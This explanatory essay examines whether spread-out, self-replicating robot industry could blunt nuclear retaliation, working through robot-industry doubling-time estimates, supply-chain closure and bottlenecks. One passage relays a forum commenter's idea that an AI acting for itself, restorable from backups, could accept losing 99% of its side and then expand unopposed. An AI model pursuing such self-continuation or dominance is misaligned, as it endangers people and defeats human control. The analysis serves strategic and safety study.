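# Self-replicating robot industry and what nuclear retaliation could still destroy

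## The threat of nuclear retaliation and the argument from robot industry

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. When the threat works, it is because the attacker would lose things it cannot bear to lose, above all its people and its industry. Some writers on advanced AI have suggested that robot industry could weaken this threat. A country whose factories run without human workers, are spread across thousands of places and can build more factories might lose most of them in a war and rebuild them fairly soon. Retaliation would then harm that country less and do less to deter it.

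The suggestion concerns two states, a leader and a retaliator. The leader is ahead in AI and automated industry and is considering a move its rival would find intolerable, such as a war or an ultimatum. The retaliator has fallen behind but still has nuclear weapons, and its threat to use them deters the leader. If that threat stopped working, the leader might be able to turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all rivals.

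### Second strike, countervalue and counterforce

An arsenal deters an attacker only if some of it would survive the attack. A state that could lose every missile in a surprise attack can make only a weak threat of retaliation, and it has a strong reason to fire early. Strategists therefore consider a state's second-strike capability as well as its number of warheads. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani defined this capability as a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and called a secure second strike the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence.

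Submarines contribute the most to keeping the ability to retaliate secure. Sam Winter-Levy, the other guest, told the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, that American submarines are so hard to find because a searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar and almost every other electromagnetic signal, and a submarine on patrol can stay under for months. As long as a few survive, the attacker has to expect retaliation.

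Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat this expectation as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never entered into total war. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of work that people can.) *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of AI risk, adds two other causes: luck, and the slow pace of weapons development, which gave each side time to adapt before the other could disarm it. If the Americans had had modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers, both sides would have had reason to strike first.

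Nuclear planners divide targets into two kinds. Counterforce attacks aim at the enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, lists missile silos, submarine ports, bomber airfields and the garrisons of mobile launchers as the places where most of an arsenal sits in peacetime. Countervalue attacks aim at the enemy's people, cities and industry. After a first strike, many of the attacker's silos are empty, so the state that was struck gains less from counterforce and its threat of retaliation rests mainly on countervalue.

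Cold War planners considered both people and industry when deciding what nuclear retaliation had to destroy. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told Congress in early 1968 that the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter. Industry mattered because a state without steel, fuel or fertiliser cannot arm itself or feed its surviving citizens, and it would face rivals whose factories still stood. From 1974, American guidance for nuclear war went further and made the Soviet capacity to recover a target in its own right, so military planners were concerned with the speed of an enemy's recovery long before anybody connected it with robots.

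The planners also had little need to choose between the two, because workers lived near the factories and a warhead aimed at an industrial city would destroy both. A factory that runs without workers can be built far from any city.

### Three ways to weaken the threat

A rough formula helps to keep the possibilities apart. Suppose the leader would gain G from the move it is considering. The retaliator would respond with probability p, n of its warheads would arrive, and each would on average do damage d, measured by how much the leader minds it. Retaliation deters when

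p × n × d > G.

This calculation leaves out a lot. Damage is not strictly proportional to the number of warheads, and governments do not reason with this formula. But it shows which part of the calculation each method of weakening retaliation affects.

The leader could lower n by destroying the weapons before launch. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the attacker must find every silo, mobile launcher, bomber and submarine and hit them all at nearly the same moment, or else damage the command system so thoroughly that no order to retaliate gets through. Command systems have backups, including hardened satellites and airborne command posts, so a strike on them would more realistically delay retaliation by minutes or hours while the attacker hunts the remaining weapons. Decoys and camouflage are cheap. Submarines force the attacker to use warheads on wide stretches of sea,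 and China, with about 600 warheads, could hardly spare them. The essay considers a disarming strike unlikely to succeed on its own.

The leader could also lower n by intercepting what the retaliator launches, but this has long been expensive. Interceptors that meet warheads in mid-flight cannot distinguish them from decoys, and interceptors that hit rockets during launch must already be overhead, wherever the launch happens. By the essay's figures, reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in space. A determined state could also use stealth bombers, coastal torpedoes or a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

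AI might loosen both constraints. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, so that the state ahead in AI could build faster than its rival could respond. A first strike and defences are also more effective together, because the defences only need to intercept the weapons that the strike missed.

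The remaining possibility is to have less to lose. In this case the retaliator's submarines stay hidden and its missiles get through, so n is as large as ever, but d falls. The argument from robot industry is about d, so a retaliator can't answer it, as it could the other two, by hiding its weapons better, though it might by adding more warheads.

(*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* has a different third item on its list, which it calls escalation management. The leader takes what it wants in small slices, or uses AI to persuade the rival's leaders, so that no single step seems worth a nuclear war. That works on p.)

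### Where the argument appears

The argument has no standard statement. Two of its plainest versions are reader comments on LessWrong posts. Each is a few informal sentences of assertion, with no calculation.

One comment comes from a long dispute about whether countries can safely hold back on AI. The commenter argued that nuclear weapons hold countries hostage because people live packed into cities that are easy to hit, and because vital skills sit in the heads of specialists who take years to train. The commenter thought AGI would remove both weaknesses. Robots could dig enough shelters for everybody (the commenter cited Switzerland as proof that a country can shelter its whole population), and an AI system that has learned a skill can be copied and stored.

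A sceptic objected that a nuclear war would wreck supply chains and farming, and that shelters do little about either. A commenter replied with the argument from robot industry, which assumes AI that could do every industrial task, from mining ore and refining metal to making microchips, motors and solar panels, and so could produce more robots without outside help. An enemy with 1,000 warheads would then face a country that might have factories on every square kilometre. The country could spread each step of production over several sites with only a small loss of efficiency. After a strike, radiation-resistant robots would clear the rubble, and construction machines would install new modules made in the surviving factories. Food would come from factory-made indoor farms.

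The United States has roughly nine million square kilometres of land, so one factory on each would mean about 9,000 factories per warhead. The figure overstates the protection, since a warhead wrecks much more than one square kilometre and no country will cover its mountains and lakes with factories. It also describes the end of a long build-up. The commenter expected each doubling of this industry to take months to years, and agreed that the growth becomes dramatic only once there is a lot to double. Later in the exchange, the claim became much stronger, that one or two doublings of a large economy would put it beyond the reach of nuclear weapons. Nothing in the comments supports this. An economy can double without spreading across every square kilometre, and if it grows where its factories already stand, the enemy's target list hardly changes.

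The other comment was posted on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. The essay describes a scenario in which the United States and China cover their interiors with self-replicating factories, but uses it to argue that Russia would become economically irrelevant by comparison. It does not address how the factories would affect the force of a second strike. A reader asked whether the author had overlooked this. The reader wrote that AI infrastructure can be widely spread and that AIs that a strike "kills" can be restored from backups. The reader argued that an AI could therefore accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and then expand unopposed.

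This claim is more extreme than the one about 1,000 warheads, and it depends on two conditions. The party that treats the loss as minor must be an AI acting for itself, with no citizens to lose, and its enemy must be completely gone. If even a damaged enemy remained, the surviving 1% would have to rebuild while facing an opponent with strong reason to stop it. The essay's author agreed in reply that a party able to rebuild itself is harder to deter, but argued that states which care about their civilians remain much easier to threaten.

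### The argument in five premises

Put together and tidied up, the comments amount to something like this:

1. Automated industry replicates fast. Once machines can build more machines without human labour, productive capital doubles in a short time and keeps doubling.
2. The leader can spread this industry so that a useful share of it survives a nuclear strike.
3. The surviving share can rebuild the whole.
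4. Regrowth finishes before anyone exploits the loss.
5. What the leader minds losing is mostly what it can regrow.

Therefore, retaliation no longer deters the leader.

Premise 1 describes what some writers call an industrial explosion. The essay *The Industrial Explosion* says that people sometimes use "self-replicating robots" as shorthand for AI-directed machines that do physical work. It suggests that these robots may at first specialise in making more robots, because that would be their most valuable work. The premise requires an industry that can make more of itself as a whole, not a single machine that can copy itself.

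One of premises 2 and 3 could be true while the other is false. A strike might leave half of all factories standing and still stop the recovery, if the only plants that make some indispensable part were in the other half. The commenter who gave the 1,000-warhead example recognized this, and so proposed spreading out every step of production as well as the factories in general. It is unclear whether the penalty for doing so would be small, because some products are cheap to make only in a few very large plants.

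The comments examine Premise 4 least carefully. The first comment leaves out what rivals and third countries would do while the construction machines worked. The second defends the premise by assuming that the enemy is dead. But in the case that matters for deterrence, the retaliator has just shown that it can land warheads on the leader's territory, and it may have some left.

Sceptics in the LessWrong dispute mostly attacked premises 1 and 3. One pointed out that apparently exponential growth often levels off after a few doublings, and that someone has to build the first robots, factories and computing centres before the process can start. Another wrote that destroying things costs much less than building them, and that modern economies depend on networks that are vulnerable to shocks. The second objection has some force against today's industry but less against one deliberately built with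 duplicates of everything, so its strength depends on whether anybody would pay for the duplicates in advance.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33%. They are not fully independent. Very fast replication would also make premise 4 more likely, since a shorter recovery leaves rivals less time, but it would not make premise 5 any more likely.

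A weaker conclusion, that retaliation would deter the leader less than it used to, is much easier to reach. Any regrowth the leader can count on lowers d somewhat, so some prize G that was not worth the risk before is worth it now. How far d falls depends mostly on premise 5. If the leader cared equally about its people and its industry, and the industry came back immediately and at no cost, d would fall by half, and the retaliator could restore its old threat by landing twice as many warheads.

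## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

How fast an automated industry can copy itself depends on the ratio of the new capital it can make in a year to the capital it already owns. Suppose it owns factories, machines, power stations and robots worth K and can make new capital worth V in a year. If it puts all the new capital to work, its capital grows at a rate of V/K a year. For example, an industry with $100 billion of capital that makes $50 billion of new capital a year grows at a rate of 50% a year.

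Turned over, the ratio is a payback time. K/V is the number of years the capital needs to produce its own worth, which here is two. Doubling takes less time than that, because the first new machines start making machines before the last ones are finished. If growth is continuous, the capital after t years is K × e^(Vt/K), and this reaches 2K after

ln 2 × K/V ≈ 0.69 × K/V years.

A two-year payback therefore means a doubling time of about 17 months. The formula slightly understates the doubling time, since a half-built factory makes nothing. If all the new capital came into use at once at the end, doubling would take the full payback time. Capital also wears out, so the share lost each year must be subtracted from V/K.

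No economy today grows nearly this fast. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that this is because an extra factory is of little use without workers to staff it. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, nearly all output could go into V.

### Two quick estimates

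Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, estimates the payback time in two ways. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

The first uses national accounts. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints "billions" by mistake.) That gives a payback time of 2.1 years, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as the doubling time. With continuous growth, the doubling time would be 1.4 years. They then adjust the figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and rushing them costs more. The calculation also ignores the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. Robots would probably cost less than that, and they could work through the night, which Davidson and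 Hadshar think more than makes up for it. AI that managed every machine well might cut the time by a further factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

The second estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times the hours, and if AI controls it as skilfully as the best workers control their own hands, it gets twice as much done per hour. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. At $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months.

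Two corrections lengthen this a lot:

- The $100,000 includes only a small slice of the factory that made the robot, because the manufacturer spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production. An industry that doubles every year has to build a whole new factory for each year's robots, so that part of the cost rises tenfold.
- Doubling in five months would mean putting up factories in weeks, when one or two years is normal.

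Both problems mostly disappear if the doubling time is two years. A robot earns $480,000 in that time, which would nearly cover a fivefold rise in its price, and there is enough time for construction. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to between one and two years, then lower it back to about a year or less, arguing that AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

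*The Industrial Explosion* inverts both ratios in its summary table, giving yearly value divided by cost instead of cost divided by yearly value. Taken literally, the table would give doubling times of 2.4 years for the robot and six months for manufacturing. The worked calculations use the correct ratios. The paper is also slightly inconsistent in its conclusion. The main text puts early doubling times at around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years", citing solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years at some point.

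Both estimates have a deeper weakness. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and freight from other industries, whose capital also has to double, and much of their own output is consumer goods, such as breakfast cereal and shoes, that can't be used to produce anything. The robot estimate also relies on the $240,000 that people pay for that work now, while labour is scarce, and this price would fall as robots multiplied. The figure shows that investors would strongly want robots, but it doesn't measure how many machine-hours it takes to build one.

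*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that growth could be faster, because returns that high would attract outside money and the number of robots could at first grow faster than their own earnings would allow. This is right about the early years, when a small robot industry can get its steel and machine tools from a large ordinary economy, but it no longer holds once the whole of industry has to double.

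The researcher Carl Shulman distinguished between financial and physical returns on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, and still estimated that a robot industry would double in months. He accepted that building factories for a single year's production could raise capital costs tenfold, but expected mass production, better designs and the removal of human labour to lower costs by a factor of ten or more, roughly offsetting the increase. A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he ran a similar check on AI chips. TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. It would have to charge far more to pay off all its equipment within one year, but buyers could afford it, since a $30,000 chip that did the work of a $100-an-hour professional would earn back its price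 in 300 hours.

The tenfold saving is an assumption, and Shulman's months depend on it. Without it, the same reasoning leads back to something like a year.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, deals with the missing industries. American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving has applied it to an economy in which machines do all the work, and he gives the full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first of a series of posts.

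A toy economy with two industries shows how it works. One industry makes steel and the other makes machines, and both use the same kind of machine:

- A machine in the steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in the machine works makes one new machine a year, and each new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel.

Suppose an economy has 300 machines, with 200 in the machine works and 100 in the steelworks. Each machine in the machine works makes one new machine a year, and the steelworks produce 2,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for those 200 new machines. The stock grows at 200/300, or 67% a year, and doubles in just over a year. If no machines were needed to make steel, all 300 could make copies of themselves, and the stock would double in about eight months (0.69 × 1 year).

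No other split does better. With 150 machines in each industry, half the steel goes to waste and the economy makes 150 new machines. With 250 in the machine works and 50 in the steelworks, there is only enough steel for 100 new machines. One particular mix of industries gives the highest growth rate, and John von Neumann showed in the 1930s how to find it for any number of industries. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth falls from 67% to 57%, and doubling takes 1.2 years.

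For the real economy, Binder takes these steps:

1. Official tables for 2017 show how much each of 398 American industries buys from every other, per dollar of output. This is the equivalent of the 10 tonnes of steel.
2. Other tables show how much equipment and building each industry owns per dollar of output, and what sort. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that private firms rely on, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.
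3. Each type of capital wears out at its own rate, and the economy has to replace what it loses.
4. Household consumption and exports are set to zero, so that everything left over becomes new capital.
5. A computer then finds the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate, and that rate is the maximum.

Step 5 solves x = Ax + Dx + gBx for the growth rate g, where x lists the output of every industry, A contains the purchases from step 1, B the capital from step 2 and D the yearly replacement from step 3. In the toy economy without wear, the equation reduces to g = 1/(1 + 10/20), the same 67%.

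In the resulting economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, up from about 1% today, and construction makes up almost 20%, up from under 5%. Shifting today's economy to that mix would itself take several years.

### From free labour to a real economy

With free labour and factories used as they are now, Binder finds a doubling time of 1.1 years. That falls to 0.8 years if factories produce as much as manufacturers tell the American government they could in a national emergency, with every plant staffed around the clock but still stopping for maintenance. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the doubling time would be six months. Binder expects robots to achieve a doubling time between those last two figures.

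*The AI Industrial Explosion* then adds factors beyond free labour. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times in years, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories as used now | Emergency use | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
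| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Replacing workers with robots adds little to the doubling time as long as robots are cheap. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees. He also assumes it needs enough computing power to match a human brain, by a mid-range estimate (plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000). By his figures, if the body and the computing power both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in emergency use rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, which lowers the growth rate by about 40%. Binder later wrote, however, that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference to growth.

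Ores are a minor problem. Iron is plentiful, and although copper miners have to dig ever poorer rock, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. An economy that ran on solar panels and batteries at the prices expected for 2030 would double in about 1.5 years in emergency use, compared with 0.9 years for one that kept burning fossil fuels, before any construction delays. The row in the table assumes a smaller increase in cost.

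Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows. An economy that doubles every ten months would double more than twice while materials sat in an unfinished factory for two years. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Six months is about right for a factory that takes a year to build, because materials arrive throughout construction, the last of them just before the factory opens. If every building took twice as long, the doubling time would rise by only a month or two, and the argument would still hold.

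Consumption causes the largest change and is also the easiest factor for a government to control. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much a society saves when investment returns are very high. In that model, people reinvest a bit more than half of what they could. Binder gets 20 months for an economy that reinvests exactly half. He thinks competition between countries would push the share higher, because after two years a country that reinvests everything would be producing about twice as much as an otherwise equal country that reinvests half.

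For a state preparing for war, though, missile interceptors, other weapons and shelters count as consumption because they make no new machines. The leader therefore can't grow at the fastest rate in the table while spending heavily on arms and civil defence, and its actual growth would probably be closer to the slower figures in the last row.

These figures are for the United States. Using coarser tables for 18 rich countries, Binder finds an average doubling time of 1.3 years with free labour. Germany is the slowest, at 1.8 years. The 18 countries do not include China, the other obvious candidate for leader.

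### Better methods, and the limit from energy

Every figure so far assumes that robots would make things the way Americans made them in 2017. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In a robot economy it would be the other way round.

Binder has since estimated what would happen if firms reconsidered which existing methods to use. They could do without offices, car parks and payroll departments. They could bring average plants closer to the standard of the best ones, and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years is wasteful when the economy doubles every year. They could also return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery, since robots would make labour cheap. A steel mill from 1947, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne.

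Together, these changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. An automated factory clearly doesn't need facilities for workers, such as canteens, and removing these gives a doubling time of a little over nine months. The rest of the reduction depends on how much engineers can cut the cost of each type of machine and how easily each industry can replace labour with machinery, and the evidence on both is limited. Consumption would also slow this economy, as it slows the one in the table.

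Energy is the slowest part of the system. With present technology, a solar-powered electricity industry needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, far longer than steelmaking or machine tools. An economy that depended on it would double in about 1.4 years even without the canteens. However, most of a solar panel's bulk protects it from 25 years of weather. Binder has worked through a design for thin panels that last only one year, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, and finds that it could produce the energy needed to build it in about ten days. Including the panel factories and the time needed to build them, such a system could double in about 16 days.

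That limit applies only to energy. The design needs decades of engineering improvements and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It also leaves out chips, robots and machine tools, whose supply chains are much longer. In a simple test on today's methods, making energy free would cut the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

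### Flies, rats and doubling in weeks

The other basis for very short doubling times is biology. *The Industrial Explosion* considers fast-reproducing animals with brains, since a self-copying machine would need to follow complicated instructions. A fruit fly becomes an adult in about seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so its population can double in days in ideal conditions. A rat population, the more cautious comparison, takes about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar take "days or weeks" as the fastest that robot industry could ever double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions simpler organisms that double even faster, such as duckweed, a floating plant that takes under two days, and a bacterium that takes under ten minutes.

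They also try to show that industry could reach such speeds before it fills the planet. Manufacturers usually cut their costs by a steady proportion each time total production doubles. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots exist, and a twentieth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion, so there is room for production to grow a billionfold. Depending on how fast costs fall, the doubling time shrinks from a year to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is absurd, and the same method produces all three, so the method is a poor guide to where the shrinking stops.

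Animals prove that the laws of physics allow fast copying, but they are a less useful guide to how fast an industry could copy itself. A laboratory fly is given its food, and its doubling time doesn't include the time it takes to grow that food. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, also pointed out that bigger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, and an industry that makes computer chips is more complicated than a rat. Shulman agreed about the trend but attributed much of it to the effort of finding food. Farm chickens with unlimited feed, for example, grow enormous in six weeks. He added that humans take years to grow up partly because each child has to learn everything from scratch, while a trained AI can be copied onto a new machine at once.

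The reply about learning is convincing, but the reply about food is less so, because a factory's equivalent of food is refined metal, pure silicon and electricity, and much of the capital in Binder's tables is used to make them.

### How many robots there are now

Robot production is still far from a self-copying loop. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Averaged over all types of robot, yearly output doubles about every three years. The doubling time ranges from six months for humanoids, which started from almost nothing and sell mainly for research and marketing, to about eight years for robotic arms, which have been around for decades.

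People run the factories and do most of the assembly, so none of this measures how fast robots could build robots. But it does show how far there is to go and what would run short first. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. All the suitable reducers made today would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers require very precise machining but no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding production.

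Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to replace most manual workers at the end of 2027. They think output of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030 if suppliers expand reducer production aggressively. Much of the first year would be spent building factories, which takes 6 to 9 months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. If each robot does the work of four people, a year's output of 10 million would add the labour of 40 million workers, so the loop could become important within a few years of the robots being good enough.

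Wars show how quickly a determined government can expand production. American fighter plane production grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and by 180% a year after the country mobilised. Even with huge government spending, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

### Why many economists expect slower growth

Most economists who study automation expect growth far slower than an annual doubling. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most developed version of this case in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat production as a chain of tasks, each a "weak link", so doing one task extremely well makes up only a little for doing another badly. If two tasks are equally important and about as hard to substitute for each other as is typical (an elasticity of one half), unlimited output at the first would only double the total,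 because the second would still limit production.

Jones and Tonetti fit this model to American growth since 1950 and run it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, growth explodes, but only around 2060. The acceleration is slow in both cases because people still do some of the tasks. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth can speed up.

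Binder has two answers. First, many of the weak links are irrelevant to physical production. Childcare and singing may stay human and become very expensive, but steel output can still double every year. Second, production could grow a lot even if people still had to do a few tasks. If they had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it ran out of workers. Binder thinks slow adoption and regulation would delay the process, but that some country would always be tempted to go ahead.

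Growth theory supports the first answer. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines can replace workers completely. The key number in the simplest model is "how many machines a machine can build per year", which is V/K again. Growth can be rapid even if machines can replace people only in making other machines. Trammell and Korinek also consider whether land and raw materials would stop growth. A fixed resource slows growth in the long run, but humanity uses less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface, so energy use could double about twelve times before reaching that limit.

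Much of the disagreement is therefore about when full automation will arrive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes once the last weak links are gone, and Binder says his figures apply only if they are gone. The argument about deterrence assumes a leader that already has such an industry, so a late arrival would postpone the problem without changing it. Nearly complete automation could change it, because Binder's twentyfold margin depends on having plenty of people free to do the remaining tasks, and a nuclear strike might kill many of them.

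### A range of doubling times

Four doubling times cover the estimates:

- **Two years.** The leader uses present-day methods, has automated everything, and spends around half of what it could reinvest on its people or its armed forces.
- **One year.** The methods are the same, but the factories run almost without a break and nearly everything they make goes into more factories.
- **Six months.** The leader has also redesigned production around cheap robot labour, using techniques that already exist or once did.
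- **Two weeks.** This is speculative. It requires the whole of industry, chips included, to keep pace with a solar power system that nobody has built.

The first two estimates are based on measurements of real factories and mainly assume that machines can do all the work. The six-month estimate requires several uncertain improvements to all succeed. The two-week estimate is based on a calculation about one industry and the example of animals.

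## What must survive for an industry to rebuild itself

The doubling times above are all for a complete industry, in which mines, smelters, machine shops, chip plants and power stations supply one another. According to Premise 3, whatever survives a strike can rebuild the rest. This is true only if what survives includes every link in that network, even when the surviving fraction s (the share of productive capital still working after the strike) is high.

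### Closure

Von Neumann, whose growth model Binder used, was also the first person to work seriously on machines that reproduce. In the 1940s he imagined a machine in a sea of spare parts. It reads instructions from a tape, picks up parts until it finds the ones it needs, joins them together, and copies the tape into the new machine. This is logically possible, but it assumes a supply of ready-made parts. A team of engineers took up this problem at a 1980 summer study, which led to NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). They noted that reproduction becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough, since a robot could "copy" itself by putting a fuse into another robot that lacks only a fuse.

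The NASA team wanted to design a factory on the Moon that would build more of itself from lunar soil. They used the word closure for a system's ability to meet its own needs. The factory has to produce all its materials and parts, generate its own power and control its own work. In each case it must be able to produce every kind of thing it needs, produce enough of it, and produce it fast enough. (Solar power, which grows slowly with present technology, could fail on speed alone.)

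There are two simple ways to measure closure for parts and materials:

- **By mass:** 1 minus the mass of supplies from outside, divided by the mass of everything a new copy needs.
- **By kind:** the number of kinds of part the system can make, divided by the number it contains.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put the achievable closure at 90 to 96%. Engineers called the rest, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, "vitamins", because a factory needs only a little of them but can't do without them. Forty years later the list had hardly changed. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a spacecraft that makes many of its own parts but brings its circuitry and power cables from Earth.

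### The last one per cent

Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and contains 10,000 kinds of part. It can make all but 100 kinds, which together weigh one tonne, so closure is 99% both by number of kinds and by mass. As long as outside suppliers deliver, each tonne they send is enough to complete 100 tonnes of factory. If deliveries stop with three tonnes of these parts in store, the factory can build only three more copies. Growth stops after two doublings, from one factory to two and then to four.

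A bigger store of vitamins, the parts the robots cannot make themselves, only delays the shortage. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a probe that carries enough vitamins for 3,000 robots and counts the system as fully closed until they run out. If the number of robots kept doubling, the vitamins would run out during the twelfth doubling.

A country that only wants to return to its earlier size is in an easier position than a colony meant to grow forever. With closure C by mass, it needs a stock of vitamins equal to

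(1 − C) × (1 − s)

of the industry's original mass. If C is 99% and 60% of the industry survives, this comes to 0.4%, plus whatever the survivors need to replace worn-out parts. So incomplete closure needn't prevent recovery, provided that the leader has stored the right parts and the store survives.

Closing the gap completely is much harder. A machine that makes a missing part contains parts of its own, and some of those may also be missing. The NASA team showed that the list of missing parts stays finite if each part on it adds, on average, fewer than one new part. A list that starts with 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if the average is 0.5, and to 10,000 if it is 0.9. If the average is 1 or more, the list never stops growing.

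Materials have a similar problem. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting work from the same summer study, calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element it needed. Their own design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. An industry that used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry would have needed almost 3,000 kilograms. Either could reach 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less, so most of the soil was needed for the last few, rare elements. Ores on Earth are far richer than lunar soil, but a region with no deposit of some metal would have a similar problem with that metal. The obvious remedy is to design machines that use fewer and more common elements, even if they work less well.

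Full closure is certainly possible, because the world economy already has it. In 1980 nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy", as the NASA team admitted. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) calls this minimum the "seed mass" and says reducing it is a complicated engineering task. After a strike, the leader needs at least one complete seed, and it may not have one even if the surviving factories weigh a thousand times the seed mass.

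### Output follows the scarcest input

Two inputs are complements when having more of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other, as with engines and wheels. If an industry's inputs are strict complements, its output depends on whichever is scarcest.

Suppose a strike leaves 60% of the capacity in every sector except ball bearings, which has only 5% left. If bearings account for 1% of the country's capital, average survival is still over 59%. But if every machine needs a fixed number of bearings, the economy can make only 5% as many machines as before, and eleven of every twelve surviving factories are idle.

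This is the worst case, and stockpiles, substitution and repair would all improve it.

**Stockpiles.** Say the country used 100 units of bearings a year before the war. The surviving factories could use 60 a year, but the surviving bearing plants make only 5, so the other 55 must come from storage. If the country had stored a year's supply and 60% of it survived, the stockpile would last about 13 months. If new bearing plants took two years to build, the country would have needed to store about 183 units before the war, almost two years' supply.

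**Substitution.** Engineers can redesign machines to use fewer bearings, or a different kind. With the elasticity of one half that Jones and Tonetti treat as typical, and with bearings at 1% of costs, the calculation becomes

1/output = 0.99/0.60 + 0.01/0.05 = 1.85,

so output is 54% of its old level, not much worse than if bearings had survived as well as everything else. With an elasticity of one tenth, output is only 8%. Substitution usually becomes easier with time, because a machine built for one bearing won't accept another next week, but its successor might. Output could therefore fall close to 5% at first and recover a good deal before anyone had built a new bearing plant.

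**Repair.** Some of the missing 95% may be damaged rather than destroyed. Most importantly, repairing or replacing the bearing plants takes bearings, since nearly all machinery contains them. Managers would therefore have to send the first bearings back to the plants that make them. If the bottleneck were a product that its own factories didn't need, the whole surviving economy could start rebuilding those factories at once.

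### Ten missiles and the oil refineries

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examines an attack in which each superpower fires ten missiles at the other's oil refineries. It estimates that the attacks would destroy 64% of American refining capacity and 73% of Soviet capacity, and kill about five million Americans and one million Soviet citizens. These estimates assume that every missile works and hits its target, so the damage is on the high side for ten missiles, although an attacker could fire a few extra to make up for failures.

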